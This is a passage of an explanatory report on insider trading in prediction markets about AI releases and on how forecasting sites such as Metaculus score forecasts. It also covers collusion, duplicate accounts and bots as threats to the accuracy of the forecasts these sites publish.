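His other trades corrected the market price less. If he held nearly all his contracts until they paid, he turned $2.75 million into about $3.95 million, paying an average of 70 cents for contracts worth a dollar. Other traders already thought most of the outcomes he bet on were fairly likely. His early bets on Lamar would have pushed that price in the wrong direction, since inside information can go out of date.

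The information may also arrive too late to be useful. The 13 wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser were opened in the 40 hours before its unveiling, so even if their bets made the price accurate, readers would have learned the date less than two days early. Inside knowledge of AI research would be more useful in contracts that last for years, but insiders have less reason to trade in those because their money is tied up for longer and their employer's plans may change.

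The risk of meeting an insider makes markets more expensive for everyone else. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and a share *s* of all orders comes from insiders who know the outcome. Everyone else buys or sells at random. A market maker should treat each "buy" order as a sign that the event may be more likely. To break even, the market maker has to set

selling price = (1 + s) / 2 dollars

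buying price = (1 − s) / 2 dollars

| Share of orders from insiders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Extra cost of each contract to an ordinary buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 cents |
| 2% | 49 cents | 51 cents | 1 cent |
| 10% | 45 cents | 55 cents | 5 cents |
| 30% | 35 cents | 65 cents | 15 cents |

Dubach found a typical gap of about two cents on Polymarket for contracts near even odds. In this simple model, a gap that size would mean insiders place at most 2% of the orders, and fewer if the gap also covers other costs. The figure is for Polymarket as a whole, but the share could be far higher in a small market on one company's launch date. The 5.6-cent gap in the market on Anthropic's stock-market valuation could reflect fear of insiders or a lack of traders.

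There is little sign that ordinary traders have left prediction markets altogether. Monthly wagers grew sharply in 2024 and 2025, even as people complained about insider trading. But growth from sports betting and advertising could hide traders leaving a few small markets, so the total is weak evidence about whether they have left AI contracts.

Insider bets can also leak secrets, which is a more direct harm. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, argues that well-timed bets reveal military plans. US prosecutors have charged a special forces soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, over bets that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power. They say he helped plan the raid that captured Maduro. He has pleaded not guilty. In the AI industry, a competitor could watch for bets from new wallets and learn roughly when a model was coming out. That is mainly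 a problem for the company whose secret leaks.

The strongest reason to bar insiders from trading is that they might change the outcome. The five-minute Bitcoin contracts show that traders will do this when it is profitable. No case has been documented in AI markets, but it could happen there. Insiders' knowledge may make a price more accurate for a few days, but that benefit is small compared with the risk that somebody will delay a release or rush its testing to win a bet.

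### What platforms and employers forbid

Coplan's company, Polymarket, has since changed its position. In March 2026, it published rules against trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone able to influence the outcome, as Roberts (2026) reports in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*. The last rule covers an engineer who bets on a release date and then delays the release, even without secret information when betting. By August, Polymarket had referred dozens of its own traders to the Justice Department, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*.

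Kalshi also bans insider trading, and fined a user who had traded on information from his job with the YouTube star MrBeast. In March, it began blocking politicians, athletes and others from certain markets in advance. Sidley reported in June that a leading platform, which it didn't name, would make some users verify their employer before trading in high-risk markets. This would stop an OpenAI engineer from betting under their own name on an OpenAI launch, but not from tipping off a friend.

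In early 2026, few of the more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other businesses that Semafor contacted for *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026) had explicit policies on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception, having recently updated its policy to ban employees from using confidential information on sites like Polymarket and Kalshi.

A company may not need a special rule to discipline someone. Google put Spagnuolo on leave after the charges and called his alleged bets a serious breach of its policies. But a ban on using confidential information, like OpenAI's, requires the company to work out what an employee knew. Kalshi's ban on election bets by salaried campaign staff depends only on who they work for. AI companies could make enforcement easier by banning employees from trading any contracts on their own company and its close competitors.

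### What US prosecutors have to prove

The first criminal cases came in spring 2026. On March 31, the new enforcement director of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates futures markets, called it a "myth" that insider trading law doesn't apply to prediction markets. Prosecutors charged Van Dyke in April, alleging that he turned $33,000 into more than $400,000. The charges against Spagnuolo followed on May 27 and were the first of this kind against an employee of a public company, according to the law firm Debevoise in *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026).

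Spagnuolo faces up to 10 years in prison for commodities fraud and up to 20 years each for wire fraud and money laundering. The CFTC has also sued him for repayment, fines and a trading ban, according to a press release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026).

The prosecutors argue that he misused information that belonged to his employer. Having better information than other traders isn't enough to support that case. Someone who works out a launch date from public clues, for example, hasn't broken a duty to anyone.

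To prove wire fraud, prosecutors must also show that the information was the company's property. In July 2025, a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former executive at OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. He had bought items that he knew OpenSea was about to feature on its home page. The court held that confidential information is property only if it has independent economic value to the business. Prosecutors in the Google case therefore emphasize that Google earns advertising revenue from the surprise of its list. The defendant's lawyers reply that the information had no commercial value. Google's statement may help them, because it described the data as "marketing material" in a tool open to all employees.

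A commodities fraud charge doesn't require property, but it does require the bets to be "swaps", a legal category that includes contracts on events with economic consequences. Sidley thinks this will be easier to show for bets on Maduro's removal, which could affect oil prices, than for bets on a list of popular searches. Spagnuolo's lawyers say that the government's definition would cover a charity raffle. They also argue that US law doesn't apply to an Italian in Switzerland betting on Polymarket's main exchange, which is run by a Panama-based company and closed to Americans.

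Prosecutors might have an easier case with a contract on a major AI release. The release can affect competitors' sales and share prices, and companies keep the date secret because it has commercial value. This is untested in the criminal cases described here, none of which involves a contract on an AI model.

The trial of the soldier, Van Dyke, may provide the first answers. Prosecutors and the CFTC opposed his attempt to have the charges dismissed. In December 2026, the case was about to go to trial in New York with the question of swaps still open (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A financial regulation expert quoted by Wired expects the question to reach the Supreme Court.

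More cases may follow. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes one involving an accounting firm. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, is also watching prediction markets for insider trading. *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) singles out contracts on company earnings, which would include bets on the results of listed AI companies.

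More than 40 Democrats in Congress wrote to regulators and ethics officials in early 2026 to ask for training on how prediction markets work. In October, the CFTC proposed rules to confirm its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* describes the proposal as an attempt to keep the states from regulating such contracts. The rules could fail in court if judges decide that the contracts aren't swaps.

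## Scoring rules, and when honest forecasting stops paying

Forecasting sites that don't use money avoid most of these legal problems, but they need another way to reward accuracy. Under the proper scoring rules that Metaculus uses, someone who cares only about their average score does best by being honest. But a forecaster who wants to win a prize or produce a particular headline may do better by reporting something they don't believe.

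### Why someone who believes 70% should say 70%

Two proper scoring rules are in common use. One is the Brier score, the squared error that ForecastBench uses. The other is the logarithmic score, or log score, which depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

A perfect forecast scores zero and all others score below zero, so higher is better.

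Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance that a company will release a new AI model by June. If they report a probability r, their expected Brier score is 0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r², which simplifies to 0.21 + (r − 0.7)². This is smallest when r is 0.7. The log score also favors the honest answer:

| Forecast | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
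|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.220 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.210 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.220 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.250 | −0.765 |
| 99% | 0.294 | −1.389 |

Some reasonable-looking rules fail this test. Suppose a site gave forecasters points equal to the probability they had assigned to the actual outcome. Someone who believed an event was 70% likely would expect 0.58 points for forecasting 70% and 0.70 for forecasting 100%.

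The Brier and log scores differ mainly in how much they penalize confident mistakes. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the event happens, but lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The same mistake worsens the Brier score only from 0.980 to 0.998.

### How Metaculus scores a forecast

Metaculus bases all its scores on the log score. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with pure chance, and for a yes-or-no question it works out as

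Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂(probability given to the actual outcome))

A forecast of 50% scores zero. A forecast of 80% scores 68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits these forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897 rather than minus infinity.

The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. On any question, all the Peer scores add up to zero. A forecaster can't change what others report, so subtracting the others' scores doesn't change the forecaster's own best answer.

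Metaculus averages both scores over the whole time a question was due to be open, counting any time left after an early answer as zero. Suppose a question asks whether a company will announce a general AI system within ten years, and one does so after two. Someone who said 80% from the start would get a fifth of 68 points, or about 14. This rule removes a loophole, though it seems unfair to people who were right. Such a question can end early only with a "yes", so if Metaculus ignored the remaining time, forecasters could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts as the deadline approached.

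### Forecasters who want a higher number

A proper scoring rule assumes that forecasters don't care what probability the site publishes. Suppose one of them gains L dollars for each unit by which the published probability rises, where a unit is the whole distance from 0 to 100%. The forecaster also values each unit of Brier score at w dollars. If the site published this person's forecast directly, their payoff would be

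payoff = L × r − w × Brier score

Moving the forecast away from the true belief p adds (r − p)² to the expected Brier score. The gain from the higher number grows in proportion to the move, while the penalty grows with its square, so a small exaggeration always pays. The best report is

r = p + L / (2w)

For example, an advocate of AI regulation believes there is a 20% chance of a general AI system by the end of 2035. Each extra percentage point on the published forecast is worth $10 to their campaign, so L is $1,000.

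| Value of the score to the advocate (w) | Exaggeration | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 1 point | 21% |
| $5,000 | 10 points | 30% |
| $2,000 | 25 points | 45% |
| $500 | 80 points (the most possible) | 100% |

In the second row, the advocate gains $100 from the higher number and loses $50 in expected score.

Long-range questions make this worse because a distant score is worth less today. If the advocate values the score at $5,000 but discounts the future by 10% a year, a nine-year wait reduces w to about $2,120 and raises the best report from 30% to 44%. Metaculus also doesn't score questions that it annuls or finds too ambiguous to settle. If the advocate thinks there is a 50% chance of that, w halves and the best report rises to 67%.

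The log score discourages extreme forecasts more, because a forecast of 100% risks an infinite penalty. If each unit of log score were worth $500 to the advocate, the best report would be 65%. The bias is in the same direction under either rule.

Having many forecasters adds protection. When a site publishes the mean of 100 forecasts, one report moves it only a hundredth as far, and the advocate's best exaggeration in the $5,000 case falls from 10 points to 0.1. But this protection depends on the other forecasts being independent. If someone opens an account only to move the number, w is close to zero, and no scoring rule will deter them from exaggerating because they care so little about the score.

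A site could ask people to disclose their interests. Metaculus' *Community Guidelines* ask forecasters to do so when they discuss how to settle a question, for example by saying how many points they stand to win. The guidelines don't ask for similar disclosure with forecasts, although an employee of an AI company or a campaign group may care much more about the published date than about points.

### Prizes for coming first

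Contests can distort forecasts even when nobody cares about the published number. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters and one prize. The first thinks an event is 80% likely, and the second thinks it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they consider 20% likely. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens, which they consider 80% likely.

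Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 Kaggle contest on college basketball by modeling both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five, the places that earned prizes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that tournaments on Metaculus gave forecasters reason to distort their probabilities and withhold useful information.

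Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. Their solution is a lottery in which more accurate forecasters have better odds. With n forecasters,

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

Here, each score is 1 minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which rises or falls with how accurate they are relative to the others. In the two-person example, the forecaster who believes the probability is 80% now expects a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly reporting 80%, and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%.

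The drawback is that luck largely decides the winner. In a lottery with 100 entrants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 2% chance of winning. For contests with many questions, the researchers propose holding a separate lottery for each question and awarding the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of questions grows.

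This can take a very large number of questions. Suppose two forecasters compete, one with an average Brier score of 0.18 and the other with 0.20. The better forecaster wins each lottery 51% of the time. Over 400 questions, they would win the contest about 66% of the time, and reaching 95% would take almost 6,800 questions. The contest would encourage honest forecasts, but it would be a poor way to identify the best forecaster.

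Metaculus chose a different compromise in March 2024. It adds up each forecaster's Peer scores and divides the prize money in proportion to the square of that total. Anyone with a negative total gets nothing. Metaculus calls this method "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions.

Squaring still rewards some gambling by people with low totals. Suppose two forecasters reach the last question of a large tournament, and they and everyone else believe the event has a 70% chance of happening. Forecasting 70% leaves their totals unchanged, while forecasting 80% adds 13 points if the event happens and subtracts 41 if it doesn't.

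| Total before the last question | Expected squared total after saying 70% | Expected squared total after saying 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 2,836 |
| 500 | 250,000 | 247,801 |

Exaggerating raises the weaker forecaster's expected prize by 13% and lowers the stronger one's by 1%. The method therefore encourages honesty among the forecasters who stand to win most of the money. Its effect on the published forecast is harder to judge, because a median gives weaker forecasters equal weight.

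### Forecasters who agree to average

A group of forecasters can also improve its combined score without knowing anything more about the event. Suppose two people believe 60% and 90%, and agree that both will report the average, 75%:

| Reports | Combined Brier score if the event happens | Combined Brier score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | 0.170 | 1.170 |
| 75% and 75% | 0.125 | 1.125 |

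They save 0.045 whatever happens. If the event happens, the more confident forecaster does worse than they would have alone, so the two have to share the gain. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) shows that the gain grows with the square of the disagreement. Two people who believe 20% and 80% gain nine times as much from reporting 50% as two who believe 40% and 60%.

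Chun and Shachter prove that colluders can do this under any strictly proper scoring rule for yes-or-no questions, including the log score, although under some rules the best shared report isn't the simple average. Colluders can also do it when forecasters are scored relative to each other, as long as the group doesn't include everyone. Metaculus's Peer score works this way, so colluders could take points from the other forecasters.

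Forecasters who collude by all reporting the mean of their beliefs don't change a site's published mean, but they can change a published median. If three people believe 10%, 20% and 90%, their median is 20%, but if they all report their mean, the median becomes 40%. Readers also can't see that the three disagreed.

Forecasters have little reason to collude on a site where most questions pay nothing. Collusion matters more when a client pays a panel of experts. Chun and Shachter point out that a middleman could collect the experts' forecasts, submit the average on behalf of each expert, pay each what an honest report would have earned and keep the difference as a guaranteed profit. *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage* (2024) offers two payment methods that keep individuals honest and prevent groups from raising their expected total reward by colluding.

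### One forecaster, several accounts

Metaculus's prize formula would reward people for entering twice. Suppose a tournament has a $10,000 prize pool, a forecaster has 300 points, and everyone else's squared totals add up to 900,000. With one account, the forecaster gets 90,000 / 990,000 of the pool, or $909. With two accounts making identical forecasts, they would get about $1,667. They could also make opposite gambles with the two accounts, because an account with a negative total loses no money.

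A betting system can avoid this problem by making rewards depend on how much money people risk and not on how many accounts they have. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, designed one in which each player states a probability and puts a stake into a common pot. Afterward, each player receives

payout = stake × (1 + own score − average score of all players, weighted by stake)

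The scores come from a proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus the Brier score. The payouts always add up to the pot, so the organizer doesn't need to add money. No player can lose more than their stake.

Suppose player A stakes $20 on a forecast of 80%, B stakes $30 on 50%, and the event happens. A's score is 0.96 and B's is 0.75, so the average weighted by stake is 0.834. A receives 20 × (1 + 0.96 − 0.834), or $22.52, and B receives the remaining $27.48.

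If A splits the stake between two $10 accounts, the weighted average is still 0.834, because the same amount of money is behind each forecast. Each account receives $11.26, for the same total of $22.52. A also can't gain by entering different forecasts from the two accounts, since each dollar earns the most on average when it backs A's honest belief.

Chun and Shachter's proof applies to this system too, so people with different beliefs can still collude. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, by Chen, Devanur and colleagues, shows that the system also gives away money to outsiders when players disagree. If one player stakes $10 on a forecast of 20% and another stakes $10 on 80%, a third who stakes $10 on 50% gets back $10.60 whatever happens. The third player needs to know the other forecasts but nothing about the event. Chen and colleagues suggest that the organizer could collect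 this profit instead.

Avoiding the weakness may mean giving up something else. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) proves that a version based on the Brier score is essentially the only betting system that resists account splitting and meets three other basic conditions, including equal treatment of all players.

Metaculus is free to enter, so to adopt this system it would have to ask people to stake something, perhaps points they had already earned. It would also have to weight the published forecast by stake. Otherwise, someone who split an account would earn no extra money but would still add votes to the median.

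### Questions that may never be settled

None of these scores can reward anyone until the answer is known. Many important questions about AI will stay open for decades, and some, such as whether a law prevented a disaster, have no observable answer. One option is to grade forecasts against other people's forecasts.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict what other forecasters would say. For example, an organizer could divide people into two groups and score each person on how close they came to the other group's median. If each group expects the other to look for the truth, each person's best guess about the other group is their own best guess about the event.

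The researchers tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned forecasters to either reciprocal scoring or a proper scoring rule based on actual outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is good evidence that the method works among people who are trying to be accurate, but the participants had no particular reason to want one answer over another.

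The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point in this game, an answer people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it. Other answers can also be Schelling points. If a well-known report predicts a general AI system in 2040, both groups may settle on 2040, and someone with good evidence for 2033 would then lose points by saying so. An advocate could exploit this without fake accounts by publicizing a particular date enough to make it the obvious guess.

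Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to make the comparison more informative. Forecasters report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After every report, there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast, q, then stands in for the truth, and all but a few forecasters receive a payment based on

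score = q × ln(r) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − r)

If the final forecast is 70%, this gives the same values as the log-score column in the first table, so a person who expects the final forecast to be 70% should say 70%. The last forecaster has seen everyone else's reports and can add their own information, so their forecast should be a reasonable substitute for the truth. Because the closing time is random, nobody knows in advance whose forecast will be final.

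The method still depends on later forecasters being honest. If everyone expects the others to repeat a convenient number, they get the best score by repeating it too. An attacker who submits 20% of the reports also has about a 20% chance of submitting the last one, which is used to grade the others.

A simpler approach is to run an ordinary prediction market and pay traders according to its last price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls such a market a bubble with no fundamental value, because the contract is worth only what the last traders will pay for it. The paper discusses a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The organizers settled it at its final prices because the replications were taking too long, and those prices correctly predicted about 75% of the outcomes. This is weak evidence for the method, since the traders had expected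 real results to decide their payouts.

For its most important questions, Metaculus uses Resolution Councils, whose members it names in advance to decide the answer. This helps when an event is hard to define, as the first general AI system may be. But the answer doesn't come any sooner, and council members gain the kind of power over it that an interested party would want.

### Metaculus's rules on bots and duplicate accounts

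Under Metaculus's competition rules, last changed in June 2025, anyone who enters more than once, whether through extra email addresses, identities or devices, loses all their entries. Winners may have to prove their identity before they receive a prize. This is a strong check on people who want the money, but someone who only wants to move a published forecast date can avoid it by not claiming a prize.

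Metaculus allows accounts run by AI under separate rules. It leaves registered bots out of its published forecasts by default, and they can't win prizes unless a contest permits it. People may use AI tools to help with their own forecasts if they make the final decision themselves. The strictest contests, such as one Metaculus ran with the research organization RAND in 2025, ban bots entirely, but the *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*, which had a $10,000 prize pool, invited people to create bot accounts.

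Metaculus (2026) also described three tournaments a year for bots, each with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reported that bots were still less accurate than professional forecasters but nearly as accurate as the site's published forecast, which helps explain why unregistered bots would be hard to spot.

An attacker might not need many bots. The published median gives newer forecasts more weight, and Metaculus estimates that on a question with n forecasters, about √n new or updated forecasts can change the median substantially, or about 20 on a question with 400 forecasters. By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast that its owner hasn't confirmed for a tenth of the question's lifetime, which is two years on a 20-year question. This removes outdated opinions but leaves fewer forecasts for an attacker to outweigh. If only 100 of the 400 remained,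 about ten accounts might be enough.

There seems to be no documented case of anyone manipulating a Metaculus forecast about AI. Sudden changes aren't good evidence of manipulation, because the weighting lets a small burst of sincere activity move the median. One question about general AI had 298 forecasters, so about 17 new forecasts could have moved its median substantially. Nearly that many arrived in one week, and the median moved. Either ordinary users reacting to the same news or one person with 17 accounts would produce this pattern. Only Metaculus has the account records that could help tell them apart.
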